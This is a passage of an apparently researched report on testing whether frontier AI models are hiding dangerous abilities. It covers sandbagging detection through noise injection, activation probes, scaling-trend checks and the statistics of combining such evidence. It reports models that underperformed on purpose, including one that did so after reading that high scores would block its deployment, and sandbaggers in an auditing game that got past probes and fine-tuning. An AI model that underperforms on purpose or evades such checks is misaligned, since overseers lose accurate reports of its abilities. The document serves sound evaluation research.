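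In early tests, adding noise to the small model Mistral-7B multiplied its score on questions about dangerous knowledge by up to 2.5 when it had been told to sandbag, compared with 1.05 when it was trying. A classifier that used only these ratios identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy, including in models it was not trained on. In another test, Mistral Large was told to do its best but came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It scored 67% on 30 mathematics problems, while two versions with added noise scored 100%.

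Later tests were much less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues found that the small gains on their sandbagging models were inconsistent, and that noise usually helped a little even when the same models were performing well. They concluded that noise doesn't distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failures of elicitation. That distinction matters less for an inability claim, since a real improvement means the first score was too low whatever the cause. A lack of improvement is the bigger problem, because for password-locked models like those of Le and colleagues, on which noise never worked, it would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

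The ratio also uses the best of hundreds of noisy runs, so luck can raise it even for an honest model. One model reached 1.14 on a mathematics test when honest and only 1.18 when sandbagging on dangerous knowledge. The ratio is undefined if the original score is zero, as Astra's was on the protein-binding test. Most tasks that matter for a danger threshold are hard, and Tice and colleagues warned that the effect might be weaker on harder tasks because noise could damage the ability itself.

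### Models that reason in their activations

These tools still work when a model's reasoning isn't written out as text. Researchers can often translate a latent token by finding the words closest to it in the model's vocabulary. On school mathematics problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered complete, correct working for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model.

They had less success with wrong answers, which matter most for an inability claim. Finding correct working behind a wrong answer would strongly suggest that the model was holding back. Finding none would be consistent with an honest failure, but also with a model that stored its working in some other form.

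Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reasoned in words with models that reasoned in latent tokens, all built on the same one-billion-parameter model. They put the answer in the question and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on it. Probes on the activations behind the final answer were the best at detecting this in most cases, including on latent reasoning.

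In mathematics, these probes worked nearly as well on a new dataset. In question answering, moving to a new dataset lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for the model that reasoned in words, and by 0.17 and 0.25 for the two that reasoned in latent tokens. For one of those two, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. A hit rate measured on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another, especially when the model reasons in latent tokens.

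An evaluator probing a looped model has to decide which pass through the layers to read. Ouro, for example, runs its 48 layers four times for each token, so "layer 8" refers to four different states.

Two studies suggest that looped models often settle the next word early. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) read eight small looped models after every loop. Six of them had settled between 76% and 89% of the words in the answer after the first loop. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) likewise found that later loops mostly adjust the odds among words already near the top. But Huginn, one of the eight models in the first study, had settled only a third of its words after one loop and needed 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

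Other information becomes readable later. When Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, the probe at layer 8 chose correctly 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. Depth may be part of the reason, since layer 8 on the third loop comes after 104 layers of computation. Probes trained on the first loop did much worse on the last, but a probe trained on the last loop did about as well on the first as one trained on the first. At least in Ouro, an evaluator who can train probes on only one loop should choose a late one.

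The last loop isn't always the best one to read, though. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro models tuned for reasoning predicted the words of a prompt best on the first or second loop and then got worse. The effect of noise also depended on the model's design. Models that receive the prompt only once produced broken or unrelated text when the researchers added noise four times as large as the starting state, while models that receive it again on every loop were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. Tice's method adds noise to the weights, which every loop reuses, so it might not follow the same pattern. Still, a score that doesn't change under noise may reflect the model's design rather than its honesty.

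An evaluator could read every loop and flag the model if any of them looks suspicious. With four loops, a 10% false-alarm rate on each would become 34% overall if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, so the evaluator has to measure how often the combined rule flags honest looped models and how often it misses looped models with planted abilities.

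## What scaling trends add

Evaluators can also judge a failed test without looking inside the model, by comparing its score with a prediction based on earlier models. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power on them, so earlier results give some idea of what the next model can do. A predicted score far below the danger threshold directly supports the claim that the model lacks the ability. If the model scores far below the prediction, either the prediction is wrong or something held the score down, and evaluators should find out which before they treat the failure as evidence of inability.

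### How to predict a score

The simplest method predicts a model's score from C, the amount of computation that went into training it. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve:

log(score / (1 − score)) = a + b log C

Suppose three successive models score 2%, 8% and 27%, and each took ten times as much compute to train as the one before. A straight line through the last two scores would put the next model at 46%. In log-odds, however, the three scores are evenly spaced, and one more step of the same size gives 61%.

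A curve of this kind holds only within one family of models, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by predicting scores from other scores. It covers 77 open models from 21 families, using their results on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and one of them, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%.

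Ruan and colleagues used these dimensions to predict performance on harder tasks, including GPT-4's performance as an agent, from the results of weaker models. Their agent tests held out only one or two models each, so they give little basis for confidence. They also published predictions in May 2024 and found them accurate for new models released by the start of September. The first reasoning models came out later that month, so this check did not test the method against a major change in how developers train models.

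The tests used as predictors also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Once every new model scores close to that limit, the test is little help in telling which is stronger.

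Perplexity is another possible predictor. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, recommends it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan also notes that it does not measure what the model gains from later reinforcement learning.

Evaluators need to know how wrong a prediction could be, whichever predictor they use. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the next model's score 95% of the time. It is wider than the uncertainty about the trend line because individual models scatter around the line. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives such intervals for various benchmarks, and nearly all of them contained the real score. Most were narrow, but those for graduate-level science questions and a test of multi-step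 reasoning were wide. The width came mainly from the scatter, so more data on the same trend would not have narrowed them much.

### Predicting the best possible score

An inability claim depends more on the best performance anyone could get from a model than on what a typical model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a performance ceiling, the score that only the best models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, fitting the ceilings to older models and checking them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that stayed under the ceiling was within 2% of the expected share.

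This is the best recent evidence that a prediction can support an inability claim directly. But in mathematics the ceiling kept rising, which means newer models got more out of the same compute. A developer who relied on the old ceiling would have underestimated them. Compute may also be a poor guide to the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less.

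### When a score is lower than expected

Suppose the trend predicts a score of 40% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the model scores 22%. The score is 18 points, or 2.25 standard deviations, below the prediction. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 24% to 56%, so the score is just below it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a model that was not sandbagging would score this low about 1.2% of the time. If the evaluators estimated the standard deviation by fitting a line to only ten earlier models, the figure is closer to 2.7%.

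When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, its score fell by about 16 points. Suppose one model in ten has some problem that lowers its score by that much. A score of 22% is about twelve times as likely from such a model as from one without the problem, so that score raises the chance that this model has the problem from 10% to 58%. It doesn't make the model 98.8% likely to be hiding something.

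That problem may have a cause other than sandbagging. The model may have refused some questions, or a tool may have failed. The prediction may be too high because evaluators put more effort into prompting the earlier models, or because those models saw the questions in training. A developer may also have removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data, in which case the model is weaker in that area than its general ability suggests, and the low score is correct. Low scores can also occur by chance when there are many tests. A model that isn't sandbagging has a 39% chance of falling this far short on at least one of forty independent tests.

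The prediction may also be wrong. In Taylor's auditing game, a wrong prediction led the blue team to accuse Yew of sandbagging, when Yew was an honest model that had been padded to look bigger.

A score that matches the prediction is only mildly reassuring. If evaluators investigate every score below 24%, they will miss almost half of the models that lose 16 points. Passing the check therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is free of the problem. A smaller standard deviation would help, but scores on the hardest subjects may vary too much.

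Evaluators can do better by comparing scores on many related tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that a model can easily lower one score, but that keeping a whole pattern of scores consistent is much harder. A model that hid only its knowledge of pathogens, for example, might still do suspiciously well in neighbouring parts of biology. This comparison wouldn't have exposed Cedar, the sandbagger in the same auditing game that imitated a much smaller model on most tasks, because a prediction from its other scores would also have been low. A prediction from its training compute might have shown that its scores were too low, which is a reason to use both kinds of prediction.

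### Changes that break the trend

A trend describes models built in roughly the same way. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, show what can happen when the method changes. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of perplexity with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capabilities index |
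|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models without this kind of training, would put o3 at about 128, but o3 scored 21 points higher. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecast that extended the slower trend would have underestimated the best models by 8 more points each year.

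Perplexity may be more useful again now that pretraining is improving quickly. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen a long way since. A developer would still need to know how much of each of the two kinds of progress it was about to make.

The pace can also change without any single new method. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models, so outsiders who fit trends to public scores may notice such a change late.

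Astra's unwritten reasoning is the case that matters most for monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates from the model's general ability that its no-CoT time horizon should be 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI measured about 30. If 5 to 9 minutes were a 95% prediction interval, AISI's result would be about ten standard deviations above the middle on a logarithmic scale, which is too far to be explained by luck. Unless contamination explains it, the trend had stopped applying, and a developer who had used it to argue that Astra could not solve a 15-minute problem without writing would have been wrong.

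A better predictor might have reduced the error. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish its models' no-CoT horizons alongside their perplexities, since the two are closely related. Evaluators would then have a trend for the ability they care about rather than for general ability. They might still not have anticipated Astra, because a change of architecture can improve unwritten reasoning without changing perplexity.

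### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Ruan and colleagues studied four tasks thought to follow this pattern, including subtracting three-digit numbers and unscrambling words. When they plotted enough models, performance on each task followed a smooth but steep curve, and they could often predict the rise from models that did only slightly better than chance.

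Extrapolating from earlier models helps less when they all score zero, as may happen on the hardest tests of dangerous abilities, because there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) partly addresses this by giving models hints of varying strength. A weak model that fails the original problem may solve it with a large hint, and the size of the hint it needs shows how far it is from solving the problem unaided. The paper found that accuracy changes predictably with hint strength and model scale, and used this to forecast scores without hints. But it excluded benchmarks on which every model scored zero without a hint, so its results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.

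Even people who can see all the data have been surprised by frontier models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki describes giving the company's models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Groundbreaking results started when log-perplexity reached about 0.76. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and he expects more at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. An accurate forecast of perplexity can therefore fail to show that a model is about to cross a danger threshold.

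### When the earlier models were hiding too

A trend fitted to earlier models' scores includes any hidden underperformance in those scores. In the example above, the trend predicted 40% and the model scored 22%. If all the earlier models had also scored 16 points below their ability, the trend would have predicted 24%, and 22% would have looked normal. The consistency check can therefore catch the first model to hold back, but not one whose predecessors held back by a similar amount.

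For this reason, older models with readable reasoning make a better baseline than newer ones without it. OpenAI's specialised monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's instructed sandbagging on multiple-choice questions, so a developer that ran such a monitor on Sol's tests would have some grounds to trust the scores. A trend based on such scores then provides some evidence about the abilities of models whose reasoning traces reveal less. This evidence weakens with each new generation, because the prediction extends further beyond the last model that evaluators could check.

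### Forecasting rare successes

Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small number of attempts to a large one. A model may fail a thousand times in testing and succeed once among the millions of requests it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such successes for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They estimated the probability that each request would work, rather than recording only whether it did, and could often calculate this probability from the model's own word probabilities. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

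The method assumes that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability that any one of them works shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the most effective request in a hundred works one time in 10⁶, and the most effective in a thousand works one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the most effective request in ten thousand will work about one time in 460, and the most effective in a hundred thousand about one time in 60.

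When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how often the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a request forecast to work one time in 60 might work one time in 6.

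This method helps evaluators test an inability claim about a model that rarely succeeds, because they can detect a small chance of success without waiting for a success. It doesn't help when the failures share a cause. If a model hides its ability on every request, the measured probabilities of success will all be low, and so will the forecast. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but a determined attacker would try something new. When a model reasons at length before answering, evaluators can't easily calculate the probability of an answer directly, so they have to sample many attempts.

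### How much weight a trend can bear

Suppose the pass mark for a dangerous ability is 60%, and the trend predicts 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The pass mark is five standard deviations away, so the chance of reaching it is about 3 in 10 million, provided the trend holds. Let t be that chance, q the probability that the trend doesn't hold, and r the probability that the model reaches the pass mark if it doesn't. Then:

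P(model reaches the pass mark) = (1 − q)t + qr

With illustrative values of q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the answer is 3%. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a narrower prediction interval would barely change it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by backtesting, or using older results to predict newer ones that are already known. Backtesting gives some idea of q, but only for the kinds of change that have already happened.

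q may be small enough for the trend to justify lighter testing if the model is a slightly larger version of a familiar one, with the same architecture and training. But q could easily be a half for a frontier model with a new design. The same calculation then gives 15%, which is far too much doubt for an inability claim that rests on the trend alone.

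## Combining the signals into one level of confidence

A developer deciding about a model usually has several pieces of evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, none of which is strong enough alone. The developer can combine them with simple arithmetic if their errors are independent, but this gives far too much confidence if they can all go wrong together.

All figures in the following example are assumptions. Evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. They then get four results that all point towards inability.

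| Signal | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited failure | The model fails the task even after fine-tuning | 10 |
| Probe | A probe for deliberate underperformance detects nothing | 3 |
| Ablation | Removing a direction linked to holding back doesn't raise the score | 2 |
| Trend | Earlier models predict a score well below the danger threshold | 4 |

### Multiplying the ratios

A 20% chance that the model has the ability means odds of 4 to 1 that it lacks it. If the four signals are independent, the evaluators can multiply those odds by each ratio in turn:

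4 × 10 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 960

The four ratios together come to 240, and the odds are now 960 to 1. The residual doubt is 1 in 961, or 0.10%.

Independence is a demanding condition. A model that has the ability but doesn't reveal it under fine-tuning must be no more likely than any other model with the ability to go undetected by the probe, the ablation and the trend. The signals must also be unrelated among models that lack the ability.

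The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of a piece of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so weights are added where ratios would be multiplied. In base 10, the four signals have weights of 1.00, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.60, for a total of 2.38. The measure is useful because it separates the evidence's contribution from prior belief. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which software is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing and 99.5% likely after it passes. Faulty software would also pass 33% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3, and most of the final confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the tests.

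Keeping the prior separate also helps evaluators avoid counting evidence twice. If they based the 20% on how earlier models did, they have already used the trend, and multiplying by 4 uses it again. Without the trend, the combined ratio is 60 and the doubt is 0.41%. Splitting one kind of evidence into several parts can also inflate the total. Ten probes with a ratio of 3 each multiply to about 59,000, but this may be far too high if they were trained on the same examples, because they may all miss the same models.

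### One cause that defeats all four

Now suppose that, if the model is capable, there is a 5% chance that a shared cause of failure defeats all four signals. The model might hide its ability in a way that survives fine-tuning and that neither the probe nor the ablation picks up, and the earlier models behind the trend might have done the same. The four results would then look just as they would if the model lacked the ability. In the other 95% of cases, the signals work as before. If the chance of these results from a model without the ability counts as 1, then:

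P(four results | capable) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/240) = 0.054

The combined ratio is 1/0.054, or 18.5, so the odds are 4 × 18.5, or 74 to 1. The doubt is about 1 in 75, or 1.3%, which is thirteen times the earlier figure.

The calculation has the same form as the one for repeated attempts at a single test. The ratio also has a ceiling, which is 1/0.05, or 20, here, however strong the four signals are. The table shows the ratio as each signal is added.

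| Evidence so far | Ratio if independent | Doubt | Ratio with a 5% shared cause | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited failure | 10 | 2.4% | 6.9 | 3.5% |
| and the probe | 30 | 0.83% | 12.2 | 2.0% |
| and the ablation | 60 | 0.41% | 15.2 | 1.6% |
| and the trend | 240 | 0.10% | 18.5 | 1.3% |

The trend has a ratio of 4 on its own, but adding it last improves the combined ratio by a factor of only 1.2. By then, the shared cause accounts for about 93% of the remaining doubt, so improving the individual signals helps little. Making the probe twice as informative would reduce the doubt from 1.33% to 1.28%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 0.72%. Even a 0.4% chance of a shared cause would double the doubt that the independent calculation gives.

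Several signals failed together on at least one known model. Oak, the hacking sandbagger in the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, got past both the probes and the training on other tasks. Someone who multiplied those two results would have grown more confident in a false conclusion. Oak's makers trained it to behave this way, so it shows that such models are possible but not how common they are, and the 5% remains a guess.

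### When nobody knows how the signals overlap

The 5% calculation applies the ratios 10, 3, 2 and 4 only when no shared cause is present, so the signals' overall miss rates are higher than these ratios suggest. Fine-tuning misses 10% of capable models when the shared cause is absent and all of them when it is present, for an overall miss rate of 14.5%.

Evaluators who test a method on models with planted abilities measure its overall miss rate, which already includes misses from any shared cause present in those models. Suppose the four ratios are based on overall miss rates and none of the signals ever gives a false alarm. A ratio of 10 then means that fine-tuning misses 10% of capable models, whatever the cause. The probe misses 33%, the ablation 50% and the trend 25%.

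If nobody knows how these misses overlap, the share of capable models that get past all four signals could be anything from zero to 10%. It can't be higher because fine-tuning alone catches 90% of them, and it reaches 10% if every model that gets past fine-tuning also gets past the other three signals. In that worst case, the combined ratio is 1/0.10, or 10, so the odds are 40 to 1 and the doubt is 1 in 41, or 2.4%. The elicited failure alone would give the same result.

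Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Fréchet bound, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for arguments whose parts may overlap heavily. In one of their examples, two lines of evidence each give 49% confidence in a claim. Together they give 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the combined confidence could be anywhere between 49% and 98%.

False alarms can lower the worst-case ratio further. Suppose the probe flags 10% of models that lack the ability and misses 30% of those that have it, which again gives a ratio of 3. In the worst case, the probe misses every capable model that fine-tuning also missed, but still flags 10% of the models that lack the ability. A negative probe result is then slight evidence that the model is capable, and the combined ratio falls from 10 to 9.

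### What the trace did for the other signals

All four signals may show no sign of the ability either because the model lacks it or because a single cause has kept them all from detecting it. A readable reasoning trace could help tell these cases apart.

OpenAI's measurements of its trace monitor can be used to estimate how much this could help. Suppose that the whole 5% is sandbagging and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 99% of cases, roughly its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of an unnoticed shared cause falls from 5% to 0.05%. The doubt is then 0.11%, almost the figure for independent signals, so multiplying the four ratios would be nearly justified. If it catches 11%, roughly the most favorable estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the doubt is 1.2%, which is barely better than having no trace at all.

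Losing the reasoning trace probably makes a shared cause more likely as well as harder to find, although this claim rests on argument rather than measurement. If a model has to write out its plan to hide an ability, the developer may notice the plan during training and act on it. A model that can hide the ability without writing anything is more likely to reach the final tests still hiding it.

A design change that makes reasoning unreadable can also weaken the probes and the trend, without any intention on the model's part. When a developer moves to a new architecture, its old probes may stop working and the trend from its old models may no longer hold. There are signs of both: the question-answering probes of Ferreira and colleagues transferred less well when models reasoned in latent tokens, and Astra's unwritten reasoning was far ahead of the trend.

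### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers have faced a similar problem with software for decades. When one argument could not justify enough confidence in a critical system, they added another and called each one a leg. The safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs, as Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) mention in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

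More evidence of the same kind is not enough when it all rests on the same uncertain assumption. Suppose a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. This gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided that the tests represent real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, the doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. Further tests can reduce the original 1% but not the doubt about the assumption. A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification could help, because it depends on the specification being right rather than on the tests being representative.

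Bloomfield and Littlewood would call two legs independent if each gives 90% confidence and together they give 99%, so that the doubts multiply. They think real arguments will seldom meet this condition. Even when they do, evaluators have to be careful about which doubts they multiply. In the four-signal example, the elicited failure on its own would leave 2.4% doubt, the probe 7.7%, the ablation 11.1% and the trend 5.9%. Multiplying these gives about 0.001%, which is about 85 times lower than the correct answer for independent signals. This is too low because each figure already includes the evaluators' initial 80% confidence, so the multiplication counts it four times. They should instead multiply the ratios and include the prior once.

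Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled how much a second leg of evidence might add to the first. In a reasonably plausible version of their model, adding a formal proof to testing cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. That reduction, which took a formal proof here, is roughly what the four-signal example attributes to one probe.

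The two legs in their model were connected through the specification. If it was wrong, the proof would establish the wrong thing, and the oracle, the standard for judging whether the software has passed a test, would probably be wrong too. In some versions of the model, a fully successful second leg even lowered overall confidence, as the silent probe did in the worst case above. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. But they noted that engineers had also tried building several versions of the same software, hoping they would fail independently. They wrote that this independence had proved "extremely elusive".

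### Bayesian networks and intervals

Littlewood and Wright's model is a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to the ones that depend on it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its fact for every combination of the facts that point to it. When someone learns one fact, software can update the probabilities of all the others.

The simplest network for the four signals has a node for whether the model is capable and another for whether the shared cause is present, with arrows from both to every signal. It gives the same 1.3% as before. Networks become more useful when a cause affects some signals and not others. If the shared cause defeats fine-tuning, the ablation and the trend but leaves the probe working, the calculation becomes:

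P(four results | capable) = 0.05 × (1/3) + 0.95 × (1/240) = 0.021

The ratio is now 48 and the doubt is 0.5%. Protecting the probe from the shared cause has cut the doubt by more than half, although the probe itself is no better than before.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how a network can help find the weak point in an argument. In their software example, which they say uses made-up probabilities, faulty programs passed the tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle was unreliable. When they added a check before testing that the specification was testable, the figure fell to 13%. They think the benefit comes from having to consider how the parts of an argument depend on one another. A computer can't derive these dependencies from the safety case, because a safety case usually records which claims support a conclusion but not how those claims affect each other.

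Since most of the inputs are guesses, evaluators can also replace each one with a range. If the prior is between 10% and 30%, and the chance of the shared cause is between 2% and 10%, the doubt in the example is between 0.3% and 4.3%. The ratios matter much less, since halving their product from 240 to 120 raises the central estimate only from 1.3% to 1.4%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and that much of the uncertainty comes from the limits of what they know. A range shows some of that uncertainty to the person who has to decide.

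The worst case of 2.4% allows for unknown overlap, but it takes the individual miss rates for granted and does not cover the chance that the whole calculation is misconceived. To include that chance, evaluators can adapt an average that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for risk. If they are 90% sure that the four-signal calculation fits the situation, and would otherwise return to their original 20%, the doubt is 0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.2%, which is higher than the 2.4% worst case.

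### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many people who work on safety cases distrust calculations like these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. The interviews come from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), which also describes counting how many of the known defeaters the assessors have resolved, instead of using probabilities. A case with seven of its eight defeaters resolved would score 7 out of 8. But this method gives every defeater equal weight, and in the four-signal example a single unresolved one accounts for nearly all the doubt.

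Graydon and Holloway (2017) took twelve published methods for calculating confidence and altered the examples until many of the results became implausible. One example, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, concerns a system that is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another example, nineteen strong claims outweighed a very weak one, even though the argument needed all twenty.

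Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that nobody should calculate probabilities until the argument is sound. This is the central rule of their framework, Assurance 2.0. The developer first builds an argument in which every claim follows from the claims and evidence below it, with the conditions for each step written down. Critics then look for defeaters, and the developer has to answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The case is finished only when everyone is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Under this rule, an incomplete list of hazards would stop the case before anyone could hide the gap by averaging.

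Bloomfield and Rushby still think numbers are useful at that last stage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have exposed the misunderstanding. They also acknowledge that relying on numbers can be dangerous. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were much too low, even though engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

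Under Assurance 2.0, the four-signal example would probably be rejected before any calculation. The possibility that the model is hiding its ability is an unanswered defeater, and it is too large to call negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect developers to have a near-complete understanding of how their system works, which no developer has of a frontier model, and they treat AI systems separately in other work. Their rule is good at preventing one kind of mistake, such as entering a ratio of 3 for a probe without knowing whether the probe works on the new architecture at all. It is less useful for choosing between imperfect cases. Applied strictly, it would reject nearly every inability claim about a frontier model without distinguishing those with much better evidence from the rest.

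Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to a fragment of a frontier AI safety case on cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues. The fragment claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, which is true only if seven conditions hold. Multiplying illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90% in each condition gave 17% overall, and a more cautious method that adds up the doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% would have required about 99.3% confidence in every condition, and the fragment is only a small part of a full case.

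Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either method for general use, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument. But they conclude that multiplying is exactly right for the three main steps of this fragment, in which the developer has to detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then shut the model down. Each step depends on the one before, so if there is only a 48% chance of detecting the attack in time, the plan really is weak.

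The four signals in an inability case all bear on whether the model would fail even if someone tried hard to make it succeed, so each can make up for weaknesses in the others. The remaining premises of the standard argument, however, must all hold. For instance, the proxy tasks must be necessary for the dangerous work, and the model must go on failing after its release. If there are four such premises with 1% doubt in each, and 1.3% doubt remains after combining the signals, the doubt about the whole case could be as high as 5.3%, and up to 4% would remain even with perfect signals.

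Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the final figure means little as an absolute value. They would use it to compare versions of an argument and to find where more work would help most. They still recommend that developers assess confidence this way as models become more capable, because the effort improves the safety case even when the final number is poor. They found no standard guidelines for assessing confidence for frontier AI, and they want some to be developed. They also want people from outside the company to help search for defeaters. Executives should see the quality of the evidence and the extent of scientific agreement alongside any number.

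To produce numbers without human experts, Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, act as a panel of experts and revise their estimates over as many as five rounds. The resulting estimate of the chance that models scheme and get past fine-tuning was 19%, with a standard deviation of 5 points over ten runs. Using this figure in place of the 5% in the four-signal example would raise the doubt to 4.6%, though the two don't measure quite the same thing. The method is reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues value, but the 50 instances all had the same training and so probably make the same mistakes. The small spread between runs is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is right.

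### Evidence that fails differently

How much a fifth signal would help the evaluators in the example depends on whether the shared cause can defeat it too. A signal with a ratio of 100 that the shared cause also defeats lowers the doubt only from 1.33% to 1.24%, while a signal with a ratio of just 3 that the shared cause can't affect lowers it to 0.45%. Barrett and colleagues express the same idea in terms of surprise. A second piece of evidence adds most when, if the claim were false, people would not have expected it after seeing the first. A model that hides its ability during one test is likely to fail the next one too, so the second failure adds little.

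Using different teams is the easiest way to add some independence. One of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples is two groups of experts who analyse the same evidence without communicating. A second team may word a prompt better or notice that a tool is missing, and it may have less of a stake in the result. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe. But people trained in the same field can make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated how accurately they had measured quantities such as the speed of light, even though groups all over the world were checking the measurements. A model that hides its ability from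 one team can also hide it from another.

Combining different methods adds more confidence, provided that they don't share a weakness. Fine-tuning and probes are a fairly good pair. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability even if no one knows how the model hides it, while a probe may detect the hiding even if the model resists training. In the auditing game, probes gave high deception scores to Cedar, the other sandbagger, when its transcripts had revealed nothing. A probe and an ablation are a worse pair if the evaluators ablate the direction that the probe found, since a mistake about that direction would undermine both results.

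The most valuable addition may be evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. If a developer removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data, its records of what it removed are the same whether or not the model sandbags. This evidence can fail for other reasons, because the filter may have missed documents or the model may work out what it was never taught. A forecast from training compute is also unaffected by the model's sandbagging, as long as the earlier models it is based on did not sandbag. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the existing safety cases for frontier AI for neglecting the decisions developers make before and during training. It points out that aircraft are safe because of choices engineers made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument for their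 safety.

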